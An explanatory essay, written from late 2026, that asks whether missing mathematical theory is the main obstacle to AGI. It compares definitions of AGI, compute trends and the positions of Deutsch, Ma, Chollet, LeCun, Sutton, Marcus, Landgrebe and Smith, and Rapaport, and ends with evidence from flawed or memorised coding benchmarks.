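# Is missing mathematical theory the main obstacle to artificial general intelligence?

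## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Several large companies are trying to build one, and researchers disagree about what is stopping them. Some blame the lack of a theory of intelligence, while others name computing power, unfinished engineering, law or moral objection. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that AGI's builders would have to model.

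### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of that paper, coined the same term in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists well over a dozen proposed tests for AGI and concludes that none is generally accepted.

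AGI has existed for several years under the loosest definition in use. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, counts the first large language models (systems trained to predict text, such as those behind ChatGPT) as AGI because people could ask them for an open-ended range of things. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 and said that this likely marked the onset of AGI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), put the bar at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks and judge that current models are superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough".

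*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition, which requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of a total score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both models are now old, but the unevenness of the scores matters more than the totals. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in something new and keep it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, traces the verdict that these models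 are not AGI to the rule that a system must reach parity across the whole profile, so that one deep gap is enough to fail.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind have a different list of ten cognitive faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and calculate what share of the people the system beats on each faculty. They set no single pass mark. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile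 on all ten would match almost anyone in it. Nobody can yet measure all ten with confidence, because good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Arguments about whether AGI needs new ideas depend a good deal on which of these definitions they use. A system that is perfect in nine of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list, but cannot store a single new memory, would score 90%, and a reader who asks only for "most" cognitive tasks might well call it AGI. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, ask when a model will pass 95% on the same scale, which this system could not do. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close nearly all the gaps in GPT-5's profile, but they think continual learning, which means learning lastingly from new experience after training, needs a breakthrough. This one missing idea is an obstacle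 to AGI on their account because memory storage counts for a tenth of the score and the threshold is above 90%. Under a stricter definition, more would be missing. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet in order to learn. By that standard, the whole method of training is inadequate.

The dispute is still about more than wording, because even OpenAI's economic definition may implicitly require lasting memory, unless written notes turn out to be a good enough substitute. An employee who forgot each week what they had learned the week before would be of limited use.

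### How present systems learn

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers called weights. A picture or a sentence enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as setting negative totals to zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and the last layer's numbers are the answer. At the start the weights are random, so the answer is useless. To train the network, a program feeds in an example, measures the error, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After a great many such steps, the network can often handle examples that were not in its training data. Engineers wrote the procedure for correcting the weights, but they did not write the rules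 that the trained network follows and usually cannot work them out from the weights.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one), two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Running the finished model also takes compute, and a model that reasons at length before it answers uses much more.

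Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, the compute needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet on ImageNet, an image recognition test, has since fallen by a factor of about three each year, or about nine every two years. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware per dollar, 2.5 for increased spending and 3 for better algorithms, which gives 11.25, and they round this down to 10. They stress that every factor is uncertain, and they cite another estimate that efficiency alone grows sixfold each year. Effective compute treats better algorithms and more chips as interchangeable, which makes forecasting easier but hides how much each contributed to progress.

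A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token from an enormous body of text. Predicting well requires grammar and a fair amount of knowledge about the world. The prediction error falls in a regular pattern as the model, its data and its compute grow, and the formulas researchers fit to this pattern are called scaling laws. Developers then usually train the model further so that it follows instructions and solves problems. After that, its weights stay fixed. Khoja and Hiscott describe the models of 2025 as "frozen" in this sense, because a model can use the information in its current text but loses it when the session ends. Much of what looks like memory in a product comes from the harness, the software around the model that manages its notes, tools and repeated attempts. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the model and its harness together. They acknowledge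 the odd consequence that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness.

### What makes an input a bottleneck

The inputs to AGI are compute, data, research ideas, engineers' time, and the legal permission and public tolerance needed to use the rest. The bottleneck is the input that would bring AGI forward the most if it increased while the others stayed fixed. Even an input that is scarce, expensive and much discussed may not be the bottleneck.

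Suppose a laboratory has a hundred promising ideas but only enough chips to test ten of them a year. Chips are the bottleneck, because more chips would bring results sooner and another idea would only lengthen the queue. If the laboratory had a hundred times as many chips, it would test all its ideas within weeks, and ideas would then be the bottleneck even though their supply hadn't changed. A diagnosis that was correct ten years ago may therefore be wrong today, and one that is correct today may be wrong after the next round of data centres is built.

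Two inputs can also limit progress at the same time. If the laboratory has ten ideas and enough chips to run ten tests, doubling either one alone gains it nothing, but doubling both doubles its output. In such a case, neither input is the main obstacle. How often real research is like this depends on how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. The historical record is a poor guide, because compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown fast for a decade, and neither stayed constant long enough for the effect of the other to be measured alone.

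The same reasoning applies to a system's abilities. Khoja and Hiscott suggest that a system is arguably only as capable as its weakest ability. If so, a better mathematics score brings a system hardly any closer to AGI while its memory storage score is zero.

### Three kinds of mathematical framework

People who say that AGI needs a mathematical framework may mean that it needs a formal definition of intelligence. One such definition is the Legg-Hutter score, named after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI is the ideal agent that maximises this score, but no real computer can run it. A definition of this kind specifies what counts as success, but not how to build a system that achieves it.

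Others want a theory of how trained systems learn. It would explain why a network with billions of weights can handle new examples when it could have memorised the old ones, or predict which abilities will appear in a larger network. Parts of such a theory exist. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved that as the layers of a network grow infinitely wide, its training approaches a much simpler equation that mathematicians can analyse. Real networks have finite layers, and the result describes only part of their behaviour.

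The most ambitious demand is for a principle from which engineers can derive a working design. An example from control engineering is the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Rudolf Kalman assumed in 1960 that the object moves according to linear equations. If the noise also follows a bell curve, his filter gives the best possible estimate of the object's position, in equations that an engineer can program directly. Nobody has derived a general intelligence this way.

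A person can believe that AGI needs a new idea without believing that it needs any of these. Khoja and Hiscott expect a breakthrough in continual learning that they compare in scale to the first reasoning models of 2024. That breakthrough might turn out to be a training trick that works for reasons nobody understands. A person can also consistently believe that engineers can build AGI without a theory but can't build it safely without one, because a system that has passed every test may still behave differently in a situation that no test covered.

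### An early claim to have the principle

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought in the 1950s that they were close to the third kind of framework. With J. C. Shaw they wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that kept its problem-solving method, means-ends analysis, separate from its knowledge of any particular problem. The program compares the present state with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks up an action that reduces differences of that type. If the action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new goal, and the program repeats the process. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car will not start without a new battery, so the parent must now find a garage.

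The program solved logic exercises and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and by 1969 George Ernst and Newell had run it on eleven kinds of task. But a person first had to describe each task's objects, its permitted actions and the table that matched actions to differences, and in many problems that description is the hard part. As problems got larger, the number of possible sequences of steps also grew too fast to search. Simon had predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do. By the early 1970s, the agencies funding the research had begun to doubt his prediction.

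Newell and Simon nevertheless stated their principle in its most general form in 1976. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant a machine that stores symbols as physical patterns, combines them into structures, and can create, copy, change and destroy those structures. A digital computer is such a system, and in their view so is a human mind. One program's failure to generalise does not refute the hypothesis, which is only that some large enough and suitably organised symbol system will be intelligent. But the hypothesis is a weak guide to building such a system because it does not specify what organisation is suitable. Some researchers have looked for a better principle ever since, while others concluded that the search was a mistake and that a machine should get its knowledge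 by learning.

### What the strongest systems can do in late 2026

At the end of November 2026 the best AI systems can do things that few people can, but they are still unreliable at work that many people do every day. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to discover the goal itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a difference that AGI Society also records.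 On 17 November OpenAI replaced it as its flagship with GPT-6.2 Astra. By OpenAI's own account in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the new model answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five attempts and got the rest wrong at least once. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank it first on their test of economically valuable work but call it bad at software engineering. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Goertzel, whose book gave AGI its name, told Musser in September that the earlier Astra had only done faster what he could have done himself.

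## The view that a theory of intelligence is missing

Some researchers think the best systems are so uneven because nobody understands intelligence or, therefore, knows what to build. They differ widely on how much is missing. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, thinks the field has yet to start on the real problem. The heads of the largest AI laboratories talk about needing one or two more discoveries.

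### An explanation of how people create explanations

Deutsch set out his argument in the essay *Creative Blocks* (2012). It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate anything that a physical object does, in as much detail as anyone wants. Deutsch proved a version of this from quantum theory in the 1980s.
2. A human brain is a physical object, so some program would do everything a brain does. AGI is therefore possible.
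3. People can create new explanations, and no other animal or existing program can.
4. A programmer cannot get this ability by specifying the right outputs in advance, because anyone who could write the specification would already have the explanations.
5. Extrapolating from past experience does not produce explanations either.
6. Programmers therefore need a theory of how minds create explanations before they can write the program, and finding it is a job for philosophy.

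*Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, disputes the claim about imitation. It argues that no description of atoms defines a vehicle or a game, because those words make sense only where there are purposes. But a program that imitated a brain atom by atom could play a game without containing a definition of one, so the objection doesn't show that AGI is impossible. The post agrees with Deutsch that present programs lack creative thought.

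His claim about specifications is more doubtful. Deutsch gives the example of dark matter, the unseen mass that physicists infer from its gravity. To list the acceptable explanations of it, a programmer would first have to invent them. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter replies that a program doesn't need such a list, because it could generate hypotheses at random, work out their implications and compare those with existing data. Others answer that there are far too many hypotheses to try, and that calling creativity "search" is like calling sculpture a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. Checking an explanation is easier than inventing one, so the specification problem does not make AGI research hopeless, but nobody in the discussion knew how to generate good candidates quickly.

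Deutsch argues against extrapolation by pointing out that he had seen thousands of dates beginning with 19 but was not surprised when they began with 20, because he understood how calendars work. His critics in the same discussion say that this example counts only against a very naive statistician. Solomonoff induction, a formal method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and its fit to the data, could learn how dates progress from enough examples. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues more carefully that Bayesian updating, which revises the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, can choose among existing guesses but cannot produce a new one. Solomonoff's method avoids this difficulty by including every computable hypothesis from the start, but no real computer can do this.

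The 2019 essay also rejects the way engineers now train AI. Deutsch argues that chess programs have improved since Alan Turing's 1948 design because programmers confined the search ever more narrowly to moves that lead towards checkmate. An AGI could instead decide to play for the most interesting position or invent another game. It has no fixed standard of success, so he concludes that programmers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, a requirement that would rule out every large language model.

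Deutsch nevertheless likes language models. In Sana's September 2025 podcast interview, *The beginning of infinity*, he guesses that they have doubled his writing speed. But he calls AGI the one kind of program "that we don't understand even in principle", and says that the first sign of progress would be a published theory of what general intelligence is. He would not look for that sign in a machine's behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a test he has accepted from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Decoder's *True general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed a future GPT-8 would be convincing evidence of general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. He may be sure that no such machine will appear before the theory does, but that is a prediction about engineering and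 does not follow from the proof that AGI is possible.

The missing theory could be short. Apes cannot create explanations and people can, so Deutsch argues that the information behind the ability must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. But a LessWrong commenter points out that if intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees have three, the difference in DNA describes only the fourth, which is useless without the other three.

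### A mathematical account of memory

Yi Ma, a computer scientist who has taught at Berkeley and the University of Hong Kong, insists that the missing theory be mathematical, which Deutsch does not. In *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022) suggest that neural networks are expensive, opaque and prone to losing old skills because their builders lack an integrated understanding of intelligence. They offer two principles. Under parsimony, which concerns what to learn, a system should find the simple structure in what it observes and store it in the most compact and organised form. Under self-consistency, which concerns how to learn, the system should minimise the difference between what it observed and what it can regenerate from what it stored.

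They illustrate simple structure with photographs of a rotating pen. Each photograph has millions of pixels, but only one number, the angle of the pen, changes from one to the next. If the world contained no such regularities, nothing would be worth learning.

To turn parsimony into something a computer can maximise, Ma and colleagues use an encoder, a function that converts each picture into a much shorter list of numbers. They then calculate how many bits it takes to record a typical list to a fixed precision. For data that follow a bell curve this rate has an exact formula,

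R(Z) = ½ log det(I + αZZ*),

where the columns of Z are the encoded pictures, Z* is Z with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix and α is a constant. The objective is the rate reduction, ΔR(Z) = R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z), in which Rᶜ is the average rate of the separate classes of picture.

Suppose the encoder places each of two classes, cats and cars, along a line, with a spread that contributes 15 to αZZ*. If the lines are at right angles, the whole set takes ½ log₂(16 × 16) = 4 bits and each class takes ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, so the rate reduction is 2 bits. If both classes lie along the same line, the whole set takes ½ log₂ 31, or about 2.5 bits, and the rate reduction is about 0.5 bits. An encoder that maximises the rate reduction therefore keeps cats and cars apart.

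Ma and colleagues derive a network from this objective. They start with the raw data and repeatedly move them a little in the direction that increases the rate reduction. Each move expands the whole set, compresses each class and adds the result to what was there before. This is very close to one layer of ResNet, a standard image network that engineers had already developed by experiment. The link to the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, is looser. To make it, Ma and colleagues replace (I + αZZ*)⁻¹ with I − αZZ*, an approximation that works only when αZZ* is small. In the cats and cars example, the correct factor is 1/16 and the approximation gives −14. They then add more matrices, which the network has to learn from data, and they call the connection a conjecture.

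Parsimony alone could throw away too much. A network that maps every cat to a single point can sort pictures, but it cannot redraw any of them. Ma and colleagues therefore add a decoder, which rebuilds each picture from its code, and run the encoder again on the rebuilt picture. The system compares the two codes, Z and Ẑ, and never the pictures themselves, because the rate formula holds for tidy codes and not for raw images. But different pictures can have the same code, so matching codes do not guarantee a good copy. For this reason training sets the encoder and decoder against each other:

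max (encoder) min (decoder) ΔR(Z) + ΔR(Ẑ) + ΔR(Z, Ẑ).

The last term is the difference between the original codes and the rebuilt ones. Training adjusts the decoder to eliminate this difference and the encoder to reveal any that remains.

A proof shows that a very similar game has the right solution when the data lie on flat surfaces. In 2022 the realistic case of curved surfaces was still open. In an experiment on 50,000 small pictures from ten classes, the codes fell into groups that matched the classes even though the system had no labels. The paper acknowledges that its extension of these ideas to three-dimensional vision and decision making is speculative.

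Ma's claims have become more modest since 2022. The 2022 paper expressed the belief that the two principles "govern the function and design of any intelligent system". Ma Lab's *Preface to Version 2.0* gives the group's textbook a new subtitle, *A Mathematical Theory of Memory*, and treats more advanced forms of intelligence as open problems. In *Pursuing the Nature of Intelligence*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, Ma hopes for true intelligence "at least at the level for a predictive and generative memory". In the textbook's last chapter, Ma Lab objects that existing models only learn how data are distributed and make inductive inferences from them, unlike people at their best. Deutsch would agree, but he could make the same objection to a system that compresses pictures and redraws them. Ma has a partial theory of how trained networks learn and a principle for designing a certain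 kind of memory. So far the principle has mostly explained designs that already worked. A new design that clearly beat them would be much better evidence for it.

### New architectures and new ways of learning

Other critics of present methods ask for something narrower, a better definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer who created a popular programming library for neural networks, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, his formula divides the difficulty of generalising by the sum of what the system knew at the start and the experience it received, then averages the results over many tasks. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play chess equally well, one from fifty games and the other from fifty million, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

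This definition of intelligence is formal, but nobody can apply it exactly. Chollet measures difficulty and knowledge by the length of the shortest program that would do the job, and no general method can find that length. He uses the ARC-AGI puzzles as an approximation. The definition explains why he is dissatisfied with present systems. *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data, which stores information like a database. With its weights fixed, such a network may have enormous skill and still be poor at acquiring more. Chollet proposes combining networks with a search for short programs that solve the task at hand.

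Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* illustrates the inefficiency with driving. A learner in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the real miles alone amount to over 100,000 times as much practice. The difference is large even allowing for the sixteen years a teenager has already spent learning to see and move.

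Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the remedy is a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. His design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next token, and many video generators predict pixels, including unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves. JEPA encodes the present and later scenes separately, then predicts the later scene's code from the present one's, so the encoder can leave out such details. Predictions would be trivially perfect if the encoder gave every scene the same code, so training needs an extra rule to keep the codes varied. Ma's objective has such a rule built in, because it increases when the codes spread out. A robot controlled by V-JEPA 2, Meta's version, moved objects it had not seen before on command. But according to the news site Transformer,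 planning with such models still works only on fairly short and specific tasks.

Rich Sutton, who also argues that general methods with more computing power beat built-in human knowledge, objects that language models learn from what people have written. He thinks an intelligent agent should have goals, act and learn from what happens next, for as long as it runs. In the 1980s he and Andrew Barto described a way to do this called temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using a later one. Suppose a commuter expects to be home in 30 minutes, drives for 10, meets a traffic jam and now expects another 30. The first estimate now looks 10 minutes too low, and the commuter can start correcting it before getting home. Researchers later found that the brain's dopamine system works in much the same way. The mathematics behind Sutton's proposal is therefore forty years old. The Waymo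 figures suggest that his proposal is not a complete answer, though, since those cars do learn from experience and still need far more of it than a person does.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine neural networks with symbols, which can express rules that hold for every case. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones. Because the last digit had always been 0, the network failed on odd numbers, whereas the rule "output equals input" works for any number. In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus lists ten such concerns and argues that deep learning needs to be combined with other techniques to reach AGI. Engineers have since supplied part of what he asked for by having language models write and run short programs, which are symbolic. They did not need a theory of intelligence to do this.

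### What laboratory leaders concede, and where the money has gone

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and the next five an age of scaling. Now, he said, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Patel asked how machines might learn the way a teenager learns to drive. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a critical post about the interview, quotes his reply that the teenager has a value function, a running sense of how well things are going. Temporal-difference learning estimates such a function. Sutskever added that he had opinions about how to build something similar but could not discuss them freely. The post criticizes this as evasive, since he predicts that machines will learn like people in five to twenty years. It may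 be evasive, but a company founder also has commercial reasons to keep a promising idea to himself.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI to take one or two more big breakthroughs. Altman went almost as far in 2026. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes him as betting that there is "another new architecture to find", as great an improvement as the transformer was over the LSTM, the leading language network before it. Marcus takes this as an admission that AGI needs the new architecture, but Altman bet only that a much better architecture exists, which leaves open whether AGI needs it.

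Several new companies are trying the alternatives. LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build world models that an agent can plan with. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Chollet co-founded Ndea to work on program search, and David Silver, a frequent collaborator of Sutton's, founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue learning from experience. Despite this funding, the publication Transformer describes some of the alternatives as still largely theoretical and mentions at least one start-up that has told nobody what it is doing. World models are further along. They already produce realistic images and help to train self-driving cars. The V-JEPA 2 robot, however, was Meta's work, not AMI Labs'.

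| What is missing | Who says so | In particular |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical theory | Ma | Measurable principles of compression and regeneration |
| A theory, not necessarily mathematical | Deutsch | An explanation of how minds create explanations |
| A new architecture | LeCun, Marcus, Altman | World models; networks with symbols; a successor to the transformer |
| A new way of learning | Chollet, Sutton, Sutskever | Learning from few examples; learning from experience; a better value function |
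| One or two breakthroughs of any kind | Hassabis | Left open |

### Whether not knowing what is missing means that a theory is missing

Only Ma asks for a mathematical theory, and his own covers memory and perception better than reasoning. The broader claim that AGI needs some theory isn't established by the fact that nobody can say what today's systems lack, though it often rests on that. A laboratory with ten untested ideas can't say which of them it needs either, but it could find out by running experiments. LeCun, Sutton and Marcus each say quite precisely what is missing, and they disagree. A good theory might settle their argument sooner and more cheaply than several billion dollars of experiments, but that wouldn't make it necessary.

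Deutsch has a better argument, because he gives a reason why experiments should fail. Trial and error needs a way to tell which attempts are closer to success, and he thinks no test can measure partial progress towards creating explanations. Yet evolution produced people without using a theory or such a test. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch considers evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objects that success would involve vast suffering, but he does not argue that the experiment could not succeed.

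His account of human evolution makes the difficulty worse. Deutsch believes early humans gained almost nothing from innovation, since a typical generation saw no progress. He thinks creativity evolved because it helped people copy one another. Nobody can imitate a complicated new behaviour, such as making fire, without guessing what each step is for. If he is right, selection for imitation produced the ability to explain as a by-product, and training a language model to predict human writing also selects for imitation.

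Deutsch would probably reply that early humans had only a few examples to learn from, while a language model has trillions of words and may be able to imitate them well without guessing at their purpose. In the interview with Sana, he agreed that a learner who understands a behaviour needs only a few demonstrations of it. This reply is plausible, but the obstacle would then be that present training does not force a system to learn from a handful of examples, which is Chollet's complaint. Researchers can change how they train a system before anyone has explained creativity.

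## The view that no mathematics of general intelligence is possible

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think nobody will ever find a theory of intelligence, whereas Deutsch and Ma think one is missing but could be found. Landgrebe and Smith made their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and defended it in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. If they are right, AGI has no bottleneck, because no increase in any input would bring it closer.

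### Models and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith hold that every algorithm a computer executes implements a mathematical model, such as the equations for a planet's orbit. If nobody can construct an adequate model of something, no program can reproduce its behaviour. They contrast systems that follow explicit equations with complex systems, which evolve, constantly exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different contexts. Human beings and their societies are complex systems. Mathematics can capture such systems only partly and for limited purposes, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no program can converse or adapt to new situations as people do.

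They say their claim is about models, not hardware. A faster chip can run a model sooner, but it doesn't supply the model. They also believe that the mind is entirely physical, so they need an answer to Deutsch's view that physics permits AGI. They dispute the principle behind his view, but their main answer would hold even if that principle were true. A computer could work out what a brain will do from the right equations and an exact description of the brain's present state, but nobody could measure all of a brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment. This point is weak because people can't predict one either. A perfect simulation of a person who copes with an open environment would cope too, and AGI requires no more than that.

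Landgrebe and Smith give a similar answer to the theorem that a large enough neural network can match any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as anyone wants. They accept that network capacity is therefore not the bottleneck. But the theorem does not show that training will find the right weights, and it assumes there is a fixed function to match.

### From a gamble to the limits of training data

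The formal part of their argument depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many separate histories at a single moment. For example, over a long enough time, a molecule in a bottle of still water spends equal time in equal volumes of the bottle, and at any instant all the molecules are spread out in the same even way.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5% a round. But over many rounds, a single player gets about as many bad rounds as good ones. A good round and a bad round together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is equivalent to a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per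 round, a loss of about 5%.

After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the starting wealth. Their average is 1.1025, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners raise the average to about 130 times the starting wealth, while the typical player has about half of one per cent left.

Machine learning also relies on averages. Training reduces a network's average error on past examples, and developers use that average to estimate its error on future cases. The estimate is reliable only if the future cases come from the same distribution, which means the same situations turn up as often as they did in the past examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is not ergodic, so the situations a system has to handle after training will always differ from those in its data. If they are right, low error in training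 does not guarantee low error afterward.

The gamble does not support this step. It is non-ergodic, but its rules never change. A program that watched a few thousand rounds would learn both factors and their odds, and could then predict correctly that the typical player goes broke. Learners struggle when the rules change, which is a different property from non-ergodicity. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. Their conclusion therefore depends on a separate premise, that these systems have too few lasting regularities to learn from, and the mathematics of ergodicity does not establish it. Nor does the lack of a guarantee prove that a learner will fail. People who learned to drive in London usually manage in Rome, although they have no statistical guarantee about its roads.

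Children also learn from a limited past and then meet new situations. If past experience could not prepare a learner for a changing world, children would fail too. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to such situations without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But on their own materialist view, the brain is a physical organ that evolution shaped entirely in past environments. The world must therefore contain enough regularity for at least one finite system to exploit. Landgrebe and Smith can still maintain that no program could exploit it, but since non-ergodicity applies to both brains and programs, they would need a different reason that applies only to programs.

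### Whether only present mathematics falls short

Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replies to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. Rapaport thinks the book asserts that no mathematics could ever model complex systems but gives evidence only that no known mathematics can.

The book compares its thesis to the halting problem, which has been proved unsolvable. Suppose a program could predict whether any given program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, so no such predictor can exist, whatever methods people invent later. Rapaport says that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind. They argue that the necessary advance would have to go further than the invention of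 calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also points out that a complex-systems textbook the book cites as an authority describes those systems as algorithmic. In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith again give no proof, only their opinion that the human mind is not capable of creating such mathematics.

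If Rapaport is right, the book's argument shows at most that new mathematics is needed, which is close to Ma's position. But he doubts even this, because an imperfect model may be enough. The book requires self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. Rapaport also argues that a model is useful because it leaves things out. In an example he takes from the physicist Frank Wilczek, knowing the position of every atom of gas in a balloon would only get in the balloonist's way.

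The book also claims that the only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies the steps of a process, from simulation, which produces the same results by any steps. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies without modelling how a person does it. Since AGI means matching what people can do, simulation would be enough.

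Landgrebe and Smith accept that large language models are partial models of a complex system and that they get syntax mostly right. Nobody had to write down equations for English to build them. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how far partial models can go, and Rapaport's reply does not settle the question. In 2023 he thought that language models only appeared to reason and plan, and he recommended combining them with symbolic programs, as Marcus also recommends.

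### The benchmark evidence

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high test scores mostly show how well developers have prepared their systems for the tests. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best reported scores were near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorised solutions inflate scores, as Landgrebe and Smith say, but the flaws included tests that rejected correct programs, which make scores too low.

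*Why machines will still not rule the world* also cites SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code to prevent memorisation. Leading models scored roughly 23% on it when it was released in 2025, though the paper acknowledges that the test's tasks are also longer and harder. The paper gives no score for any later model.

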